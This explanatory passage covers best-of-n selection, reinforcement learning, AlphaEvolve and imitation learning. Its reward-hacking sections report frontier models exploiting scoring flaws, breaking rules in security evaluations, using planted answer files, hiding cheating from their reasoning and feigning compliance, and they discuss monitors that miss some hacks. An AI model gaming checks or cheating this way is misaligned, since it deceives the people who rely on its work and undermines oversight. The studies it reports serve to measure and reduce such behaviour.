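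Suppose 20% of answers are right and each scores 8. Most wrong answers score 5, but 1% of them score 10 because they contain something that the scorer overrates. The best-scoring of n answers is right only if the n answers include a right one and none of the overrated ones, which has a probability of 0.992ⁿ − 0.792ⁿ.

| Answers generated | Chance that the chosen one is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
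| 5 | 65% |
| 15 | 86% |
| 100 | 45% |
| 500 | 2% |

Only one answer in 125 is overrated, so someone who checked the scorer on 50 random answers would probably see none. But when the system has 500 answers to choose from, it nearly always picks an overrated one.

Real scores vary more smoothly, but they can produce the same rise and fall. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat the choice as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If both kinds of score follow bell curves, accuracy first rises and then falls when right answers score higher on average but wrong answers have the wider spread. The averages decide the outcome for small n and the spreads for large n. Yano and colleagues estimate the turning point as

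n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²))

where μ is the average score, σ is the spread (the standard deviation), and c and w stand for correct and wrong answers. With averages of 1 and 0 and spreads of 1 and 1.5, n* is about 7. This is a rough guide. If half the answers are right, the best wrong score doesn't overtake the best right one on average until n is around 55. By n = 1,000 it leads by 4.6 to 4.0.

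*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured such a decline by using a large scoring model in place of human judgement and training smaller ones to imitate it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a similar set-up to work out how much it helps to train the scorer on more comparisons. In its model, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly with the square root of log n or of log M, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the scorer. Increasing M from 10,000 to a million would raise the limit it places on the gain by only about 22%.

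A system can also select more cautiously. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes a pessimistic way of choosing that leaves the scoring model unchanged, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a "soft" version of best-of-n that doesn't always take the top score. (Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the job, and it also occurs in training.) Stopping at a moderate n is even simpler, but finding the right n requires some answers whose quality is known, or assumptions about how the scores behave.

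### What extra search buys

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The solver gets two guesses. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that uses three language models to generate up to 29 candidate answers. The models produce some candidates by reading the grids as text, some by looking at a picture of them, and some by writing a program. Three model judges then read all the candidates and the reasoning behind them, and nominate the two best.

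On puzzles that Land hadn't seen, the system scored 72.9% at $38.99 per task. GPT-5.2, the model that supplied most of the candidates, scored 52.9% on its own at $1.90 per task, so the system scored 20 percentage points higher at about 20 times the cost. Land attributes part of that cost to failed calls to the models, and his own run on the public puzzles cost $19.69 per task. He also notes that newer models soon narrowed the gap on their own at a fraction of the price.

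The public run had 167 test grids. At least one candidate was correct for 144 of them (86%), but the system solved only 128 grids. It failed to select a correct candidate on 17 of the 144. On one other grid, every candidate was wrong, but a judge combined parts of several into a correct answer. The judges solved seven more grids than a majority vote would have. On one of these seven, 12 candidates agreed on one wrong answer, eight agreed on another, and only one candidate was correct.

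The candidates weren't independent either. The system stopped early on 37 grids because the first eight candidates largely agreed, and it got 36 of these right. In the remaining case, every model applied a colour key as in the examples, but the puzzle had reversed it. When candidates share a mistake like this, the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k overestimates the chance that at least one of them is right.

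Mathematics offers a much better verifier. Lean is a programming language for proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. The research organisation Epoch AI used Lean for a benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results, from September. Each of five models got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four solved none.

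Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets. Over all attempts it solved five problems:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) puts the expected price of a solution at about $10,000, based on the $300 limit and a 3% success rate. The full set of attempts cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 per solved problem. Even the benchmark run cost more than planned, because the software charged Astra's usage at another model's prices and let failed attempts cost up to $572. More attempts clearly helped on problems 548 and 571. But all 172 of Astra's attempts at 56 other problems failed, which suggests an average success rate below 2% per attempt on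 those problems.

A stronger generator may solve problems that a weaker one can't solve through repeated attempts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. Astra had repeatedly failed on at least five of the 17.

To use such a reliable verifier, someone must state each problem correctly in Lean, and the model must turn its argument into a form that Lean can check. OpenAI's 18-page solution to another Erdős problem took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on a result that nobody had yet added to Lean's library.

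### No simulator, and a bill at every use

The cart can use its map to test candidates before choosing one, just as a chess program can use the rules and a proof search can use a checker. A robot reaching for a wet bottle can't predict exactly how its fingers will affect the bottle, and if it drops the bottle, it can't go back and try another grasp. Sending an email or paying an invoice can't be undone either.

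One way around this is to learn a model of what follows from each action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains how MuZero runs Monte Carlo tree search inside such a model. One network predicts an internal numerical representation of the next state, and another estimates that state's value. But small errors in each predicted step compound over a long forecast. Search also tends to pick plans that look good only because the model is wrong about them, much as best-of-n picks overrated answers.

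Even where search works well, each new task costs as much as the last. Running Land's system costs money on every new puzzle, and solving one does not make it better at the next.

Training can replace some of this search. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero models to play the board game Hex and then varied how much they searched during play. On a 9 × 9 board, an agent trained with ten times as much computation could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the computation during play. An agent that needed a search tree of 450 positions would need only 30 after a tenfold increase in training, and two after another tenfold increase. The trade-off ends at one position, when there is no search left to replace. Jones had expected that improving play would take much less computation through search than through training. He explained the result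 by the fact that a search during play has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might come up.

A single search outwards from the door finds the cart's best next move from each of the 400 squares. If the program stores those moves, every later delivery to that door takes one lookup per move. But a new wall can make the stored moves wrong, while a program that searches before each delivery only needs an updated map.

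## Searching for a behaviour during training

A program can work out the best move for each of the 400 squares only if it has a correct map. Without one, the cart can still find out what works by driving. Reinforcement learning does this in three steps and repeats them thousands or millions of times:

1. Attempt: the policy drives the cart, picking each move at random according to its current probabilities.
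2. Score: the objective gives the attempt a reward, for example 1 if the cart reaches the door within the allowed number of moves and 0 if it doesn't.
3. Adjust: training raises the probabilities of moves in attempts that scored better than expected and lowers them in attempts that scored worse.

### The policy gradient

The usual way to adjust a policy is to change its numbers in the direction that increases

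E[A · log π(a | s)]

Here s is the situation, such as the cart's square, and a is the action the policy took there. π(a | s) is the probability the policy gave that action. A, the advantage, is how much better the attempt scored than expected. E is the average over the policy's own attempts. Training treats A as a fixed number, so it can raise the total only by changing the probabilities.

The logarithm corrects for how often each action comes up. A common action is adjusted more often because it appears in more attempts, but each adjustment is smaller because the slope of log π is 1/π.

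Suppose the policy stores one number for each direction and turns the four numbers into probabilities, which all start at 25%. The cart goes east, and the attempt has an advantage of 1. With a step size of 0.5, the number for east rises by 0.375 and the other three each fall by 0.125, which raises the probability of going east to 35%. If the advantage had been −1, the probability would have fallen to 17%.

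Maximising this formula is the same as minimising the imitation loss when A = 1 for every action and the actions come from a demonstrator. Reinforcement learning differs because the policy produces the actions itself and a negative A makes an action less likely.

All the moves in an attempt usually get the same A. If the cart bumps into a wall but still delivers in time, training makes the bump more likely along with the good moves. This error averages out over many attempts because bumps are more common in failed deliveries, but it is one reason training needs so many.

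### Eight attempts at one question

For a language model, s is the question plus everything the model has written so far, and a is the next token. The expected score depends heavily on the question. A common solution is to have the model answer each question several times and compare the answers with each other. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, give the formula for the advantage of answer i:

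Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A tiny constant added to the denominator prevents division by zero. If the model makes eight attempts and two succeed, the rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each success gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the two successful answers and lowers it for those in the other six.

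| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all the attempts in a group fail or all succeed, the group has no effect on the model and the computation used to generate it is wasted. When the model solves a question 1% or 99% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight attempts contain both a success and a failure. At 50%, over 99% of groups do. Khatri and colleagues got better final results by leaving groups with identical rewards out of each batch, and by permanently dropping questions once the model had succeeded on at least 90% of its attempts at them.

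In large training runs, some processors write answers while others adjust the model, so the answers come from a slightly older copy of the model. To correct for this, training multiplies each token's adjustment by the ratio of the current model's probability for that token to the older copy's, up to a cap. If the older copy gave a token a probability of 20% and the current model gives it 30%, the ratio is 1.5. Even rounding differences between the two sets of processors distort this ratio. When Khatri and colleagues calculated the model's last layer more precisely, the estimated limit on the share of problems it could learn to solve rose from 52% to 61%.

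### One success in a million

If walls leave only one ten-move path to the door, a policy that starts out equally likely to move in any of four directions completes it in ten moves with probability (1/4)¹⁰, or once in 1,048,576 attempts. At 20 seconds per attempt, a real cart would take about eight months on average to succeed for the first time, with a 5% chance of taking more than two years. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, every attempt before the first success scores 0, which is also the average, so the policy doesn't change.

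The first success can make later ones much more likely. If it raises the probability of the right move from 25% to 35% on each of the ten squares in the earlier calculation, the chance of completing the path rises to about 1 in 36,000. At 50% per move the chance is 1 in 1,024, and at 90% it is about 1 in 3. So a training run can show no progress for a long time and then improve quickly.

Engineers have several ways of making the first success come sooner, all of which cost something.

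A shaped reward gives points for progress as well as for success. The cart could get 0.1 for every move that brings it closer to the door, so that even a failed attempt provides useful information. But the engineer has to know what counts as progress, and a mistake can lead the reward to favour the wrong behaviour. If there is no penalty for moving away, a cart that shuttles back and forth for 100 moves gets 5, while a delivery gets 1 for progress and 1 for arriving. Subtracting 0.1 for every move away reduces the total for shuttling to zero. However, a path around a wall may start by leading away from the door, and the shaped reward then discourages the right moves at first. The hand-written rule that got stuck between three walls had the same weakness.

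A curriculum starts with easy versions of the task. If the cart starts one move from the door, a random policy succeeds in four attempts on average. Once the policy has learned that move, the engineer starts the cart two moves away, so there is again only one new move to find. Under ideal conditions, ten stages of this kind take about 40 attempts, compared with about a million without the curriculum. This only works if the engineer can set up the easier versions. Starting a robot halfway through a task is simple in a simulator but laborious in a warehouse, and starting a model halfway through a proof requires having the first half already written.

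Self-play, an important part of modern chess programs, trains a policy against a copy of itself. The copy improves at the same rate, so the policy wins a useful share of its games at every stage. This method needs a contest with clear rules. It may also leave the policy with weaknesses that its copies never exploit. Researchers beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, using strategies that amateurs can beat.

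Developers of today's language models deal with this problem by starting reinforcement learning with a policy that is already fairly good. If imitation has taught the cart to make the right move 80% of the time, it completes the path in 11% of attempts, so reinforcement learning has successes to learn from at the start. The earlier training takes computation too, and can take most of the total. Khatri and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) of reinforcement learning, which was only 3.75% of the computation used for its pretraining. The policy also starts with habits from the earlier training, and if it gives a good move almost no probability, reinforcement learning will hardly ever try that move. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new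 skills or mostly makes existing ones more reliable.

### Evolving programs

The stored result of a search can also be a program. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Google DeepMind that improves code through repeated changes and selection. The user supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs a program and scores it. A language model receives some of the better programs found so far and writes altered versions of them. The evaluator scores these, the better ones join the pool of programs, and the cycle repeats. The language model's weights stay the same throughout.

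*AlphaEvolve* reports that the system of the same name found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method. Larger matrices can be split repeatedly into 4 × 4 grids of blocks, so the saving compounds, reaching about 12% for matrices with 4,096 rows and columns. AlphaEvolve found the method by changing a program that searched for multiplication methods, and the successful version took 15 mutations, according to Google DeepMind (2025). It also improved the best known results for 13 other matrix sizes or types.

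In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution on most of them and improved on it in several cases. One of their examples shows why it can help to change programs instead of solutions. The task is to connect 50 points with as many lines as possible without forming a triangle or a loop of four. There are 1,225 possible lines, so there are 2¹²²⁵ possible drawings. A short program can describe the best drawing, which is highly regular, but not most of the mediocre ones that trap an ordinary search.

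Calling a language model is much slower than adding a line and counting again, so Georgiev and colleagues mostly had AlphaEvolve write search programs. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far. One call to the language model could then lead to millions of quick trials. The programs that did well early on tended to make big changes, while those that did well later tended to make fine adjustments.

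In a different mode, AlphaEvolve had to write one program that worked for every size of a problem. It found a general construction for one problem about sets in finite number systems. Another AI system, Deep Think, proved that the construction was correct, and a third, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean.

Computation for an easy problem cost only a few dollars with a cheap language model, but that model couldn't find the most elaborate constructions for a harder problem. AlphaEvolve works best when small improvements to a program produce small improvements in its score. Georgiev and colleagues concede that experts could probably have matched some of its improvements with conventional methods.

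Human effort is harder to measure. Georgiev and colleagues say that preparing a problem usually took up to a few hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve, describes many months of work to find the constraints and scores that would lead it to valid solutions. These accounts are compatible because finding out that an evaluator measures the wrong thing takes much longer than writing it, which can take an afternoon.

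By 2026 AlphaEvolve had become a commercial product. Beyer (2026), in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*, announced that all Google Cloud customers could use it, again by providing a starting algorithm and a goal. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that, in the first year, a neural network for planning the flow of electricity through a grid went from finding a workable solution in 14% of cases to over 88%. A logistics company shortened its routes by 10.4% compared with an already optimised method. These are the company's own figures, and it presumably chose its successes. *CodeEvolve* (2025) offers some outside evidence that the approach works. It reports that an open-source system of the same kind matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

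### How much information a score carries

A score of pass or fail contains at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the policy succeeds with probability p, the average is

H = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit at p = 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 bits at 1% or 99%. For the cart with one chance in a million, getting one bit takes nearly 50,000 attempts.

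Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares reinforcement learning with pretraining, in which a model can learn something from every token. Ord estimates that each pretraining token provides up to 16 bits of information at the start and about 3 bits once the model predicts well. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning model may have to write 10,000 tokens before it finds out whether its answer was right. That result provides at most one bit, or 0.0001 bits per token, which is 30,000 times less than the 3 bits per token in pretraining. On a long agent task with a million tokens, the difference is a factor of three million.

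Ord himself points out several weaknesses in this argument. The figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less from text. Partial credit can carry more than one bit. Bits also differ in value, because whether an attempt succeeded always matters for the task, while the exact wording of a hasty internet comment hardly ever does. He suspects that the lack of information mainly limits breadth, so reinforcement learning produces great skill at the tasks it trains on and little elsewhere. He cites DeepMind's Atari programs, where training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. This may not matter much for a recurring subtask, which often requires only narrow skill.

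In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates from OpenAI's published results for its reasoning models that it takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much computation when the model is used. The lack of information in reinforcement learning can't explain this by itself. If reinforcement learning were always 10,000 times less informative, its improvement curve would start later but rise just as steeply. The curve would be flatter only if reinforcement learning became less informative during training, which could happen if the model's answers get longer.

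Ord also estimates, in the online version *How well does RL scale?*, that an improvement as large as the step from one early GPT model to the next would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. Each of those steps took about 100 times as much pretraining, which Ord assumes is worth 1,000 times as much computation during use. He squares that figure because reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as computation during use for the same improvement. The estimate is sensitive to his assumptions. Jones's measurements on Hex, one of the two sources he cites, gave a factor of 15 for every tenfold increase in training, or 225 for a hundredfold increase, which would lower the estimate from a million to about 50,000. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on reinforcement learning are thin, and that the cost of reaching any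 given level of ability falls quickly.

Khatri and colleagues provide better data, although on a smaller model. They spent over 400,000 GPU-hours training models on mathematics problems, mostly a model with 8 billion weights. They then measured the share of attempts that succeeded on 1,000 problems they had held back, and fitted this curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the computation used, R₀ is the success rate at the start, R_max is the ceiling the curve approaches, C_mid is the computation that brings half the possible gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. The paper's best method had a B of about 2. On such a curve, twice C_mid brings 80% of the possible gain, three times brings 90%, and ten times brings 99%. After that, more computation adds almost nothing unless something else changes.

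Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000 hours. Their best method had a ceiling of 61%, with an uncertainty of about two percentage points between runs. Some methods that did better in short runs had lower ceilings, so a researcher who compares methods only in short runs can pick the wrong one.

Longer answers, larger batches and a larger model all raised the ceiling. The larger model outperformed the smaller one with a sixth as much reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that now includes these results, describes model size as the most effective way to scale up. But the held-back problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the study provides much less evidence of how well the skill carries over to other kinds of task.

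### Reward hacking

Training makes whatever scores well more common, including behaviour that scores well without being good. Suppose the tests for a programming task have a flaw, and a model exploits it in 1% of attempts and always passes. In the other 99% it attempts the task as intended and passes 20% of the time. The average reward is 0.208. Before any division by the standard deviation, an attempt that exploits the flaw has an advantage of +0.79, while the other attempts average −0.01, so training makes the exploit more common. If the other attempts passed 90% of the time, the exploit's advantage would be only +0.10.

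This is the same problem as choosing an overrated answer from 500 candidates, except that training teaches the model to repeat the mistake. For this reason, NIST, the US standards agency, warns developers to design training tasks carefully. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described models from several companies that exploited faults in scoring code, even though the models disavowed such strategies when asked and could recognise that users didn't want them.

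In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. In its tests, models had to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into simulated computer systems, within set rules. AISI counted an attempt as cheating if the model broke the rules or went beyond the scope of the task. All five models did so in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

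| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Each model had 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. That gives a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the order of models from the same company could be due to chance. AISI calls the rates lower bounds because the automated monitor that counted cases may have missed some. If runs were independent, a model with a rate of 7.8% would have a 56% chance of trying to cheat at least once in ten runs.

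Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 mostly older models on office-like computing tasks that they could solve honestly. Reward hacking rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Every model's rate rose in harder versions of the tasks, which roughly doubled the number of steps in an honest solution without adding new shortcuts. The rates reached 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. This fits the calculation above, because a shortcut is worth more when honest work often fails.

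The Center for AI Safety's CheatBench, which left a file with the finished answer within the models' reach, produced far higher figures. Channel 24's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report, says models used the file at rates from 48.2% for OpenAI's Astra to 81.5% for Grok 4.6. Claude Fable 5.1 used it in 5% of game tasks and 100% of complex report-writing tasks. The instructions didn't forbid using the file, so some people wouldn't call this cheating.

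On 1 December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes 25 reward-hacking scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, summarising TechCrunch's reporting, lists rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

One version of Astra scored 48.2% on CheatBench, and a later version scored 0.8% on Gray Swan's scenarios. Some of the difference may be real improvement, but the tests also use different temptations and count different things. A user can't predict from the rate on one test how often a model will cheat on a different job.

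### Is reinforcement learning the cause?

The best comparison in Thaman's study is between two DeepSeek models built on the same pretrained model. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on examples, had a rate of 0.6%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, had a rate of 13.9%. The gap is too large to be chance, and it appeared in all four groups of tasks. Thaman treats it as strong evidence of an association rather than a cause, because all of the later training differed. Part of the gap may come from DeepSeek-R1-Zero having no examples of good behaviour to copy.

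Within each of the four companies, models that relied more on reinforcement learning for reasoning had higher rates of cheating. OpenAI's rates rose from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3. These models also differ in ability and training data, but ability is a poor explanation because Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest success rate of all 13 models and never cheated on the standard tasks. AISI also found no link between ability and cheating, and concluded that the details of training matter a great deal. The Claude models' training also included reinforcement learning, so it evidently doesn't have to lead to a high rate of cheating.

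Work at Anthropic in 2025 provides more direct evidence. According to Thaman's summary, MacDiarmid and colleagues observed that a model that learned to reward hack during reinforcement learning on coding tasks could then misbehave more broadly in some evaluations, including by feigning compliance and acting in ways that resembled sabotage. Certain countermeasures reduced these effects.

Models can evidently learn reward hacking by copying examples of it, as well as through reinforcement learning. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* describes an experiment that trained models on examples of reward hacking with minor consequences. Their rate of successful hacking in tasks with serious consequences then rose from 28% to 78%. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, which probably made the habit easier to transfer. Many standard models also hacked in these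 tasks without this training, but they may have learned to do so during earlier reinforcement learning. To test this, researchers would have to give copies of one model the same amount of reinforcement learning, with flawed scoring for some and sound scoring for the others.

### Closing the loopholes

Thaman also tested a set of fairly simple protections, including stricter checks on the output, verification of each step and less access to files that the task didn't require. Together they cut the average rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed (83.2% before, 82.8% after). But the models had already finished training, so the protections removed opportunities without changing what the models would do if they found another. Thaman expects the benefit to shrink as better models find subtler exploits.

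Another option is to detect hacking and withhold the reward. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language model judge was very good at recognising clear cases in programming tasks, and that extra hidden tests added little. Asking the model that cheated works less well, since models in AISI's experiments described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Reading their reasoning isn't enough either. AISI found that it often didn't mention the cheating, and Thaman found an explicit justification in only 72% of cases.

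Suppose a monitor used in training catches 72% of hacks and gives them a reward of 0. Hacking then earns 0.28 on average, more than the 0.2 that honest work earns on a task the model solves 20% of the time. Giving each caught hack a reward of −1 instead would lower the average to −0.44, making hacking worse than honest work overall. But if the monitor consistently misses certain kinds of hack, those still earn the full reward, and training will make them more common.

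## Copying a capable agent

On a floor with a single path to the door, reinforcement learning needed about a million attempts to find its first success. Someone who knows the way can drive the cart along it once and record all ten moves. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that for many jobs, such as grasping, showing the right behaviour is simple, while designing a reward that produces it can be hard.

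Behaviour cloning has three steps:

1. Record: the demonstrator drives the cart, and the computer stores each situation s with the action a that the demonstrator took.
2. Fit: training adjusts the policy to minimise the imitation loss, −Σ log π(a | s), over all the recorded pairs.
3. Deploy: the policy drives the cart on its own.

If the policy stores separate probabilities for every square, it learns how often the demonstrator made each move there. Where the demonstrator went east on eight visits and north on two, it gives east 80% and north 20%. Its probabilities for squares the demonstrator never entered don't affect the loss, so training leaves them unchanged. A neural network uses the same weights for all squares, so training also affects its probabilities for the unvisited ones, but nobody has checked whether those are sensible.

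### How small mistakes grow

Suppose the demonstrator always goes six squares east and then four north. However many deliveries they make, the record contains moves for only ten of the 400 squares. If the cart slips south on its first move, it enters a square the demonstrator never visited, so its next move is a guess that may take it even further from the route. The policy's own moves have then caused a distribution shift, because the cart is in squares that the record doesn't cover.

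Ross and Bagnell bounded how bad this can get. Let ε be the policy's average error rate per step in situations the demonstrator gets into, and let T be the number of steps. If a bad step carries a penalty of 1, the policy's expected total penalty exceeds the demonstrator's by at most T²ε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, this bound is 10.

An average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps could mean that a policy has a 10% chance of a wrong first move and makes no other mistakes on the demonstrated route. If the policy never recovers from that move, it loses all 100 steps in 10% of attempts, an average of 10 steps per attempt.

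Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. Let the policy drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the demonstrator what they would have done in each of them.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on everything and return to step 2.

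With enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about uTε plus a constant, where ε is the learner's error rate in the situations it gets itself into, and u is the most that one wrong move can add to the cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1, the bound falls from 10 to 0.1. On an open floor, a wrong move wastes two moves, the move itself and the one that undoes it, so u = 2 and the bound is 0.2. But if a wrong move can send the cart down a staircase, u may be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is then no better than ordinary cloning's.

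Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A person demonstrated the steering. With ordinary cloning, more laps brought no improvement, because the laps were very similar and didn't teach the policy to recover from its mistakes. After 15 rounds of one lap each, DAgger's policy never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The demonstrator, a planning program, always jumped from some distance away, so there were no examples of what to do right next to an obstacle.

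On a handwriting task, DAgger raised the share of letters identified correctly only from 83.6% to 85.5%. Each prediction changed just a small part of the next input, so errors had little chance to build up.

### When the length of a task matters

The T²ε bound takes the error rate as given. Foster and colleagues instead ask how many demonstrations the policy needs. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, then with probability at least 1 − δ the policy's expected total reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

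8R · ln(2|Π| / δ) / n

R is the largest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of policies training can choose from, and n is the number of demonstrations. The number of steps, T, doesn't appear in the bound. If a delivery earns 1, there are a million possible policies, and δ is 5%, about 1,400 demonstrations limit the shortfall to 0.1, whether a delivery takes ten moves or a thousand. If the policy can earn up to 1 at every step, R equals T, so the bound grows in proportion to T rather than T².

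This is consistent with the older result. Foster and colleagues work with the chance that the policy departs from the demonstrator at least once during an attempt. In the worst case above, that chance was 10% and 100 steps were at stake, and multiplying the two again gives 10. They newly show that, under the right conditions, the chance depends on the number of demonstrations and not on their length. Longer demonstrations contain more examples, which makes up for the extra opportunities to go wrong.

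The conditions are fairly strict. The learner must be able to represent the demonstrator's policy exactly, and the number of policies to choose from must not grow with the length of the task, as it would if the learner needed a separate policy for every step. If the demonstrator varies their moves, the shortfall generally shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.

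Foster and colleagues also prove that, under these conditions, no method of correcting the learner can beat cloning in general. DAgger's success in the racing game is compatible with this result because the kart's steering was a weighted sum of pixel colours, which could hardly reproduce a human driver exactly.

An imitator can copy a move on a grid exactly, but its copy of a continuous action, such as a steering angle, will always be slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that these errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the demonstrator is perfectly consistent and the machine settles by itself after a disturbance. For example, an error of 1 millimetre that grows by 10% per step reaches about 12 centimetres after 50 steps and nearly 14 metres after 100.

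The proof uses two machines that the learner can't distinguish using its demonstrations. The demonstrator's way of controlling either machine would make the other unstable. Doing nothing would be safe on both, but then the learner wouldn't be copying the demonstrator.

This result holds for any method of training on demonstrations alone, provided the policy responds smoothly to the current situation, with at most a fixed amount of random noise. It does not always hold for more complicated policies. Some carry out a chunk of several actions before observing the situation again, and diffusion policies produce an action by gradually refining random noise. In simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues, ordinary cloning built up large errors, a diffusion policy did better, and chunks of four or eight actions improved the results further. Sufficiently varied demonstrations also solve the problem,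 even for ordinary cloning. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) therefore studies both chunking and better ways of collecting data.

However, exponential growth is a worst case. In one of Foster and colleagues' experiments, which used a simulated walking robot with continuous actions, the cloned policy didn't get worse relative to its demonstrator as the walks got longer.

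### Copying the wrong thing

More data of the same kind may not help if the policy has learned the wrong reason for an action. Suppose the cart's record includes its previous move. On the route of six moves east and four north, the demonstrator repeats the previous move on eight of the nine moves after the first. A policy that always repeats its last move would match 89% of those moves. When it drives the cart, it misses the turn and continues east until it hits the wall. Another thousand identical deliveries wouldn't change the 89%, and on a 100-move route with one turn the same policy would score 99%.

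de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the problem with a car. If the policy can see the dashboard, it may learn to brake whenever the brake light is on, because in the recordings the light comes on as soon as the driver brakes. With the dashboard covered, it has to learn to brake for pedestrians.

In one experiment, policies learned to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. On recorded data alone, a policy that could see the car's past positions looked better than one that couldn't, because it predicted held-out demonstrations more accurately. But it drove only about half as far and needed more than twice as many interventions.

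As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose training one network that works with any selection of its inputs hidden, and then finding out which inputs matter. They either ask the demonstrator about situations in which different versions of the policy disagree, or let the versions act and compare their rewards. With 20 inputs there are over a million possible selections, so the method tries some of them and estimates how much each input contributes. The method required far fewer questions to the demonstrator than DAgger did.

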